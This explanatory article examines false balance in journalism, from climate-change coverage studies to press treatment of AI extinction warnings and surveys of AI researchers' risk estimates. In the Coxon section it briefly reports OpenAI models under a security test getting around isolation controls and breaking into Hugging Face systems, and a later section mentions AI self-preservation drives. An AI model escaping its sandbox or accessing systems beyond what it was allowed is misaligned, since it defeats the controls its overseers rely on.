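# False balance in news coverage of AI existential risk: the charges and the evidence

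## What false balance is and how climate reporting became the standard case

False balance is the presentation of two positions as evenly matched when the evidence, or the opinion of the relevant experts, strongly favours one of them. Critics of the press also call it bothsidesism. Since 2023 they have brought the charge against coverage of AI existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. People who warn of extinction say that reporters give doubters too much weight, and doubters say the same about the warnings. The best-studied case is an older one, newspaper coverage of climate change, where researchers have counted articles, measured expert opinion and run experiments on readers.

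### Why reporters balance

The balance norm is the journalistic habit of giving each side of a dispute comparable space. Its obvious motive is fairness, which is a good reason to follow it on questions of politics or values. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) starts from an argument by the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who defended the norm for political stories but thought it was wrong for scientific ones because it makes competing claims seem to have equal scientific weight.

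Reporters also have a practical motive for balance, since most have neither the time nor the training to check a scientific claim themselves. In 1992 the communication scholars Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters described balance as "a surrogate for validity checks". A reporter on deadline who cannot tell which of two climatologists is right can still quote both accurately.

Conflict also makes news. According to Boykoff and Boykoff, the United States' holdout against other governments on emissions attracted coverage, and once the story was a controversy, journalists applied the balance norm to it. Industry opponents of climate action understood this. In a draft plan that the press obtained in 1998, they proposed to recruit and train sympathetic scientists and spend $600,000 on media relations. They would judge their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions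 about climate science.

### What the newspapers did

The two Boykoffs searched the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* for stories on global warming from 1988 to 2002. They left out editorials, opinion columns and letters, which gave them 3,543 news stories, and drew a sample of 636. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans contribute to warming, and the researchers sorted them into four categories:

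| How the article treated the human contribution to warming | Share of the 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Presented only the case that it exists | 5.88% |
| Presented both sides but emphasised that it exists | 35.29% |
| Gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 52.65% |
| Presented both sides but emphasised doubt | 6.18% |

The much-cited 53% therefore represents about 179 articles, which is a majority of the stories that discussed causes and a little over a quarter of the full sample. A 1995 *Washington Post* story shows what such an article looked like. It reported the fears of the president of the Maldives, a country threatened by rising seas, and then turned to sceptics, including a forecaster who expected the greenhouse theory to go down as "the biggest scientific gaffe of the century".

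To show that this was bias, the Boykoffs needed a measure of what scientists thought, and they used the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Coverage differed significantly from those reports in every year from 1990 to 2002, but not in 1988 or 1989. The Boykoffs treated the consensus as steady across the whole period, although the IPCC finding they cite for a "discernible" human effect on the climate dates from 1996, so their comparison is weaker for the early 1990s than for later years.

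Later researchers directly measured expert consensus, which is agreement by a large majority of relevant specialists on a stated question, based on shared evidence. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, put the share of relevant scientists who agree that humans contribute to climate change at 97%. They cite several measurements, including those by John Cook and colleagues (2013) and Bart Verheggen and colleagues (2014). The public estimates the agreement at only around 57 to 67%, according to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*. Possible reasons for the gap include news coverage and lobbyists who pose as experts.

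Newspaper coverage later became more accurate. McAllister and colleagues coded 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 by 17 newspaper sources in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 that bore on the causes of climate change, 2,397 (90%) represented the science accurately. Another 150 (just under 6%) gave human and natural causes roughly equal weight, and 113 played down or denied the human role. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, which appear in both studies, reached 91% and 94% accuracy. Accuracy was lowest in 2010, at 82%, after hackers had published climate scientists' emails from the University of East Anglia. Canada's *National Post* scored lowest of any source, at 71%, though the differences between individual outlets are significant only at the looser 90% confidence level.

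The two studies are not exactly comparable. The later one includes letters and editorials, which the Boykoffs excluded, and its categories differ somewhat. For example, it counts an article as accurate if it simply takes human-caused warming for granted, as a report on a senator's emissions bill might. These choices may account for some of the improvement, but they probably don't explain all of a fall from 53% to 6%. Maxwell Boykoff's follow-up had also already found American coverage moving towards the consensus in 2005 and 2006. McAllister and colleagues conclude that writers should stop citing the 2004 paper as evidence about current coverage, as many still do.

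The political scientist Roger Pielke argues in *Climate journalism is broken* that the correction went too far, and that the "balance as bias" thesis succeeded so well that it drove legitimate differences of opinion out of climate reporting and let advocacy pass unchecked. The counts above cannot settle this, because they measure only whether an article described the human contribution to warming correctly. An article can do that and still leave out a real dispute, such as how far warming worsened a particular heatwave.

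### What balanced coverage does to readers

Counting articles shows what newspapers printed but doesn't measure what readers took from it. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler tested whether balanced coverage distorts readers' sense of expert consensus. Everyone in his experiments saw an exact tally of expert opinion, which should have protected them from this distortion. The only difference was whether they also read a pair of conflicting comments.

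Three of the experiments, with roughly 200 to 300 participants each, used film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had given an unnamed film good, mixed or bad reviews, and estimated its overall score. Some also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews. Those who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided them. The effects were modest in two experiments, at 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations, and larger in the other, at 0.59, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it.

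A further experiment by Koehler, with 393 participants in the analysis, more closely resembled news coverage. It used statements that a panel of American economists had voted on. On one of them, that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, 93% of the panel agreed and 2% disagreed. On others, such as whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, the panel was split. Adding one comment from each side made little difference to how readers saw the split issues. On the issues where economists agreed, the comments made readers perceive less agreement and made them less inclined to think there was enough to guide government policy. The effect was again small (the interaction accounts for about 3% of the variation in ratings), but it appeared even though the true percentages were on the same screen.

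Koehler suggests several explanations but does not test them against each other. Readers may fail to account for how a comment was selected, or two opposed quotations may make them picture two camps and think opinion is more evenly divided. The experiments also avoided subjects on which people hold strong views, so they don't show how a committed partisan would respond.

Imundo (2021), working with David Rapp of Northwestern University, ran three experiments about climate change. Participants perceived less expert consensus after reading a contrarian view, even when the consensus view appeared beside it, and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. They gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that stressed the broader agreement among experts, according to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*.

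This is mostly consistent with Koehler's experiments, in which readers saw a tally of expert opinion and were still misled. Because every reader got the tally, the experiments show that paired comments can distort perceptions despite it, but not how much worse readers would have done without it. Telling readers where experts stand seems to correct some of the distortion, though perhaps not always all of it.

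### Weight of evidence, and Gerken's objection to a ban

That remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, which tells the audience how much evidence and how many experts support each position. Dunwoody, who set out the idea in 2005, asked journalists to find out where most of the evidence and expert thought lies and to report that along with the disagreement. This does not require them to decide what is true.

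The BBC moved in this direction under pressure. In 2018 the Green campaigner Rupert Read publicly refused to appear on its programmes opposite climate change deniers, and 57 politicians, scientists and writers followed with a joint letter. In its editorial guidelines that year, the BBC told journalists to aim for "due weight", so that "minority views should not necessarily be given equal weight to the prevailing consensus". In *How to balance Balanced Reporting and Reliable Reporting*, the philosopher Mikkel Gerken (2019) sees a tension between this passage and the same guidelines' requirement of "due impartiality" on all controversial subjects.

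Gerken traces the tension to two ideals. Balanced Reporting requires science reporters to present opposing hypotheses without favouring any of them. Reliable Reporting requires them to present the most reliably based hypotheses and to avoid those without a reliable basis. A reporter choosing how to present a scientist and a climate change denier cannot satisfy both ideals, because treating the two neutrally misleads the audience about the evidence and Reliable Reporting means leaving the denier out.

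Many critics would drop balance altogether. Gerken thinks this would exclude too much, because a strict rule of reporting only reliable claims would also keep out untested new hypotheses and rival explanations that researchers still need to rule out. Science depends on such challenges. A total ban on balance would also make it hard to publish a rebuttal, since a rebuttal has to describe the claim it rejects. Gerken instead proposes reporting opposing hypotheses in a way that reflects the nature and strength of the scientific justification for each. A story about whether the measles vaccine causes autism can mention the 1998 paper that claimed a link, provided it also explains that the paper rested on 12 children and misrepresented their records, while later studies of hundreds of thousands of children found no link.

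Gerken wants reporters to explain why experts believe something, not just report how many do. One reason is that some research suggests audiences hear a bare statement of consensus as partisan. The evidence that explanations work better is still indirect, as Gerken acknowledges.

### Four conditions behind the climate charge

None of these authors offers a formal test for false balance. Their work does suggest four conditions that made the charge against American newspapers sound:

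1. The dispute concerned one well-defined question. Whether humans contribute to warming is something that research can establish. What governments should do about it also depends on costs and values. The Boykoffs coded coverage of that subject too, found that 78% of 367 articles balanced cautious against urgent action, and called this biased as well. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that they ran together what the science says and what ought to be done. The objection is a good one: somebody can accept every IPCC finding and still prefer voluntary measures.

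2. There was an identifiable group of relevant experts. Researchers could count publishing climate scientists, and could tell them apart from people who merely sounded qualified. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* gives the example of the Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which purported to refute the consensus. Many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed.

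3. Expert opinion was lopsided, and evidence was the reason. Agreement alone would not be enough. The critics in Koehler's experiments agreed overwhelmingly about some films, but a reader who disliked one of those films would not have made a factual error.

4. The coverage hid the lopsidedness. Quoting a dissenter does not do this by itself. The Boykoffs judged that the articles closest to the scientific view were those that presented both sides and made clear which one the evidence favoured.

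## How the press presented AI extinction warnings from 2023 to 2026

The modern round of AI extinction warnings began in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT. A handful of articles can illustrate how reporters covered those warnings and later ones, but not how common such coverage was.

### Three warnings in the spring of 2023

In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. The letter warned of propaganda and job losses as well as machines that might eventually replace people, so signing it did not commit anyone to a view about extinction.

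Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May. He had helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, and reporters often called him a "godfather" of the field. Hinton said he wanted to speak freely about the technology's dangers, which he thought ranged from fake images online to machines that become more intelligent than people and escape human control. He had once thought such machines were decades away, but no longer did. Reporters had no obvious opposing side to call about one scientist's change of mind, as they would for a policy such as a pause.

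On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of leading AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The signatories gave no probability, and they kept the statement to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it.

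Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, covered the statement for the *New York Times*. A day later, Darcy (2023) covered it for CNN in *Experts are warning AI could lead to human extinction*, whose headline continued, "Are we taking it seriously enough?" The *Times* described the signatories in its headline as "industry leaders", while CNN described much the same group as "experts". Readers may discount a warning from industry leaders because they have a product to sell, while "experts" with no qualifier can suggest that the whole field agrees. Neither headline mentions dissent, although headlines about a new statement seldom do.

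The *Columbia Journalism Review*, a magazine about the press, gave the doubters at least as much space as the signatories. Its *Q&A* (2023) with John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, opens with a paragraph on the statement and those behind it. The next covers "many experts" who thought such warnings misplaced or premature, and critics who suspected industry leaders of exaggerating the threat to make themselves look powerful and responsible. The only doubter it quotes by name is Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. The *Bulletin* had cited the same remark in its own story on the statement.

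Readers of the CJR piece would learn that experts disagreed, but not roughly how many held each view. They might also think that Bender and the signatories were offering competing estimates of the risk, though the piece contained no estimate from either. Bender's remark was about motives and which harms deserve attention, and someone could agree with all of it and still think extinction is a real possibility. CJR's writers, Jon Allsop and Mike Laws, suggested that because experts were debating whether AI is an existential threat, journalists might have to get used to covering it in those terms.

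### The Munk Debate

The plainest example of the balance norm came on 22 June 2023, when the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, staged a debate over whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell. Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement and then a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, and then closing statements.

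Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds. Afterwards, support had fallen to 61%, or 63% by another account. The result is weak evidence about who argued better. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and an unknown number of people replied. Even a full count could have shown a drop because the larger side had more people who could switch. If about 18% of each side had switched, support would have fallen from 67% to 61% without either side being more persuasive.

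The yes-or-no format was also to some extent a false dichotomy, because it put two rather different positions on the same team. LeCun accepted that machines could become more intelligent than people and expected engineers to keep them under control. Mitchell thought that such machines were not coming in the foreseeable future and that talk of extinction distracted from present harms. LeCun was closer to Bengio and Tegmark than to Mitchell on whether superhuman AI is possible fairly soon.

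### What the content analyses measured

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. That period includes the pause letter and Hinton's departure, and it ended a day after the extinction statement came out.

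The researchers used software that labels sentences by the kind of situation they describe. For example, it labels a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images as a warning, with the artists as the speakers and the images as the topic. After the launch, the average number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became about three times as common relative to other labels.

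Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before the launch and half from after, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger. One reader said it was in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other said 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud. Broad or unspecified threats, which would probably include a bare mention of extinction, roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

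Ryazanov and colleagues interpret this as a shift from seemingly balanced coverage to much more alarmist coverage. Outlets did print more warnings, but prominent people were also issuing more of them in those months, and accurate reporting would have produced a similar increase. "Balanced" also means something different here than in the climate research. A sentence could count as neutral if it gave AI's risks and benefits equal weight, regardless of how many experts were on each side. The sample also leaves out subscription sites such as the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, two of the papers in the Boykoffs' climate study.

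Extinction looks less prominent in coverage over a longer period. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos gathered 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find 12,385 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into seven types of risk. In the American articles, socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common type, at 37.3%, followed by deliberate misuse at 31.1%.

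The type of risk that includes dangerous capabilities and loss of control appeared in 20% of American articles and 21.4% of Israeli ones, and less often in the other four countries. It also covers ordinary failures, such as chatbots with easily broken safeguards, so the share of articles about extinction was probably much lower. In covering this type of risk, right-leaning American outlets concentrated on mass harm or extinction, while left-leaning ones concentrated on unreliable systems. Allaham and colleagues support that contrast with quotations rather than a count, and the outlets they class as right-leaning supplied only 5.8% of the American articles.

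*How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen's undated review for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, concludes that industry sources tend to lead AI coverage and that reporters often take their claims at face value. A 2018 British study found that nearly 60% of articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A review of 30 studies found that most described the coverage as largely positive. Nielsen also acknowledges the contrary view of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who sees an "AI panic" in some of the press.

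Most of this research predates the boom in generative AI and doesn't apply directly to extinction coverage. Industry influence used to mean mostly optimistic claims about products. In May 2023 the heads of AI companies were among those warning of extinction, so a reporter who relied on industry sources could have produced either hype or alarm.

None of this work codes articles for balance as the Boykoffs did for climate change. Ryazanov and colleagues measured the language of danger, Allaham and colleagues measured types of risk, and the studies in Nielsen's review mostly dealt with tone, topics and sources. A comparable study would apply the Boykoffs' method to articles that discuss extinction and would need a measure of expert opinion on the risk of extinction.

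### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The largest wave of coverage came in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. He had spent about three years in AI research, mostly at OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave little argument for this belief and mainly objected to a race in which private companies take such a risk on everyone's behalf. He called for coordination, possibly including a temporary ban on making models more capable.

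Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied publicly the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote in the reply, which Stanciuc (2026) reproduces in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc cautions that the 10% figure is a personal estimate.

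Outlets reported these claims with varying care. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, included Hubinger's figure and his view that the risk from current models was low. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report, omitted the figure and softened Coxon's claim, saying that "some" people in AI development believed the technology could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column made the warning stronger. It described Anthropic "insiders" as warning that AI could end humanity this decade, although Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years.

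The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the AP. Axios reported 142 million views, and Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, cited a Bloomberg figure of more than 150 million. Views on X can exceed the number of people reached, because the same user can view a post more than once. The post that contained the claim about killing everyone had 24.1 million views when the news site Zeteo reproduced it in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026). Zeteo reported that the story soon dominated headlines and cable news, and Axios listed members of Congress from both parties who responded within two days. On the Media, a public radio programme about the press, followed on 19 September with the episode *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026).

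By 10 September some outlets were making the support for Coxon the main story. Zeteo ran a headline about nine AI experts who warned that the technology "could kill us all very soon". The news site Semafor first published *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) and, a day later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). One of those pioneers was Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former US government official. Semafor highlighted his words about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which is an existential risk but not necessarily extinction.

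Not every outlet framed the story this way. In *Scientific American*, Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, set the two Anthropic researchers beside computer-security specialists. The following table compares that article with four others:

| Report | Who warned or urged caution, in order | Who expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Straits Times (AFP), 9 September | Coxon; Hubinger; more than 1,000 tech employees; OpenAI's chief scientist; two members of Congress | Nobody |
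| Fortune (AP), 10 September | Coxon; the UN human rights chief; two unnamed Anthropic employees; Senator Bernie Sanders | Unnamed sceptics, in one sentence |
| Axios | Coxon; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; Hubinger; five members of Congress | Unnamed critics, in part of one sentence |
| Constantin, 10 September | Coxon; Hubinger; another Anthropic researcher; Christiano | A Pentagon official |
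| Hall, 11 September | Coxon; Hubinger | Two security specialists, on a narrower question |

No AI researcher who thinks the extinction warning is wrong appears in the AFP, AP or Axios pieces. The doubts the AP and Axios mentioned were about motive, namely that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem powerful. The AP followed its sentence on this with Coxon's denial that the warning was a "marketing stunt". Constantin noted that Coxon said he had left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested. That makes a financial motive less likely in his case, but it has no bearing on whether he is right about the risk.

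Constantin's headline, *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, presents two sides, but the opposition comes from a government official. A reader could easily conclude that researchers all agree and only the military objects.

Hall's article has the most technical discussion of the five, but its two sides mostly answer different questions. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a security test had got around the controls meant to isolate them and broken into systems at Hugging Face, an AI company. Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits said the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practices might be an easier place to start than alignment. He declined to predict the future. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security firm, warned that a large enough group of coordinated AI agents would eventually "figure out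 a way". Neither said Hubinger's estimate was too high.

Researchers who rejected the warning appeared elsewhere. On 10 September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded in his newsletter to Coxon's interview with CNN's Anderson Cooper, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He considered Coxon a useful witness to what people inside the companies believe, but thought that some of Coxon's claims were speculative or outside his expertise. On 1 October, three weeks after running the AP report, Fortune published a separate interview with LeCun, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). The headline also quoted him calling Amodei "deluded".

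Fortune's readers could therefore find both views, but in separate articles. A study that coded each article separately, as the Boykoffs did, would probably have classed the AP report as favouring the warning and might have classed the interview as favouring doubt. Such a study could miss that Fortune had published both, and a reader who saw only the September report would have missed it too.

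## What surveys of AI researchers show about agreement and disagreement

The best-known figures on AI researchers' views on extinction risk come from surveys that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### How AI Impacts asked about extinction

In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 responded. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published the year before in those two or four other leading conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a 15% response rate.

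In 2023 almost all respondents answered a general question about the long run. They were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Each person also answered one of three direct questions, assigned at random. The first asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second asked for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. The third, new in 2023, repeated the first but added "within the next 100 years".

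| What the question asked about | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 559, 5%, 14% | 2,704, 5%, 9% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% |
| Extinction or similar from inability to control AI | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% |

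The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. On the general question in 2023, 58% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 38% gave it at least 10%, and about one in ten gave it at least 25%. On the direct questions, between 41% and 51% gave it at least a 10% chance. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

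The answers also show a framing effect. Extinction caused by losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI advances in general, because the first is one form of the second. Yet in both years, the researchers who were asked about losing control gave higher estimates. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the groups were random, and the one asked about the narrower event should have given lower estimates. Perhaps naming a cause made extinction easier to imagine.

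Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave answers almost a million times lower than those who hadn't. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replies in the group's *FAQ* that a researcher who meant a tiny probability would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. That reasonably answers the worry about rounding, but seeing the examples might still change what researchers believe.

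Medians have been fairly stable across the published AI Impacts surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that found a lower median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. In June 2026, the AI Impacts page still listed the results of its 2024 survey as "coming soon", so the newest published answers in the series date from October 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

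### How the results were misreported

A popular version of the 2022 result was that half of over 700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction. Over 700 researchers took the survey, but only 162 answered the question behind that claim, which was about losing control of AI, and about 80 of them said 10% or more. Among the 149 who answered about AI advances in general, the median was 5%, so fewer than half said 10% or more.

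AI Impacts chose the small groups at random, so their size is not a serious flaw. In a group of 162 people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The popular version was also more accurate than its faulty arithmetic would suggest. On the general question, 48% of 559 researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, although that could include disasters other than extinction.

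Coverage of the 2023 survey contained a different mistake. In January 2024, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines announced that researchers thought there was a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey actually found that half of respondents gave 5% or more. That 5% is a median, which doesn't show how many people hold the median view. If 49 people in a group of 100 said 0%, two said 5% and 49 said 50%, the median would also be 5%, but only two people would have given that answer.

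The headlines also left out the words about disempowerment. Grace accepts that this can mislead. Some respondents wrote in that they had outcomes other than literal extinction in mind, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. So nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction.

### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined the 2023 invitation after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". In particular, respondents had to assume for some questions that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully.

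Dietterich is right about the general question, but the three direct questions don't contain the assumption he criticizes. Their medians were just as high or higher, so the assumption probably doesn't explain the result. His doubt that the answers reflect careful analysis is harder to answer, and Grace largely agrees with it. She describes the numbers as rough estimates from experts in AI, not in forecasting. She collected them because people had often said that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. A survey can show that to be false even if each estimate is poor.

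Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected to "baseless speculation about human extinction" with no mechanism specified, and thought vague scenarios distracted from more urgent harms. Grace replied that different concerns together give reason for care, and that at least one survey should ask about extinction. But van Erven's objection limits what can be concluded from the numbers, because two researchers who both answer 10% may be imagining different disasters, one of which the other thinks impossible.

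Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face (not the Melanie Mitchell of the Munk Debate), objected to the sample because AI Impacts did not invite researchers through FAccT or AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore emailed survey invitations, as she had, so that the people who respond tend to be more junior or keen to be heard.

AI Impacts has tried to limit the bias from who chooses to respond. It offered $50 for taking part in 2023, and its invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. The best evidence against this bias is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human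 machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about extinction. However, the survey still left out ethics conferences, whose members might have answered differently.

Other critics object to the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts has had support from other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing human extinction from AI as a leading priority. Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find and that her team therefore has little reason to please any funder.

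### A different question from University College London

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argued against asking researchers for probabilities, saying that it treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers to a survey that included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They read the 3,718 written answers and assigned each one up to three topics.

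| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The 3.4% comes to about 126 people. Some related answers went into other categories, including alignment and control, "advanced AI" (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding all of them to existential risk gives at most 10.4%, since some answers may have fallen under more than one category.

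Grace gives the response rate of this survey as 4%, compared with 15% for hers, while O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because about 7.6% of the people invited started the survey, but the researchers analysed only 4,260 responses, or just over 4% of those invited, after removing incomplete responses and those without consent. They offered no payment and expected some self-selection. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that the survey also predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

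Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, published the result as "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not". That title goes further than the data. Respondents could name only one worry, so a low share shows that most put something else first. Nine in ten did not name malicious use either, but that doesn't mean they are unconcerned about it. Karanam adds in the article that the 3% figure isn't the full story, since a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

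No single risk dominates experts' concerns, even when they can pick several. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 types of risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%.

### Why the two results are compatible

The same researcher could easily contribute to the seemingly opposed results of the AI Impacts and University College London surveys. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI eventually causes extinction or something similar, and is certain that it is spreading misinformation now. She would answer 10% when asked for a probability and misinformation when asked what worries her most. If both surveys describe the same population, at least a third of AI researchers must be roughly in her position, because at least 38% gave a probability of 10% or more and only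 3.4% named existential risk as their greatest worry.

The results of the two surveys are also more similar than their headlines. In the London survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, which is consistent with the optimistic majority that AI Impacts found.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that drew 111 responses, mostly from academics, to 1,090 emails. Of these respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The statements are compatible, because someone can think that a risk deserves attention and that other people exaggerate it. But a news story that quoted only the first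 figure could give a very different impression from one that quoted only the second.

Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents see future AI as a tool that people can switch off, and they tend to think the risks are overstated. Others expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

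Field thinks this lack of familiarity influences how people judge the risk, but the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read the safety literature. About ten respondents called themselves safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. Another source of disagreement is whether today's methods can lead to human-level AI at all. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. In a separate survey of 475 AAAI members, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who doesn't expect AGI soon can dismiss the extinction warnings without a view on whether it would be dangerous.

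### How much depends on who answers

Estimates are much higher in groups that have gathered because of the subject. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question was not limited to AI, so some of that figure may reflect nuclear war or other causes.

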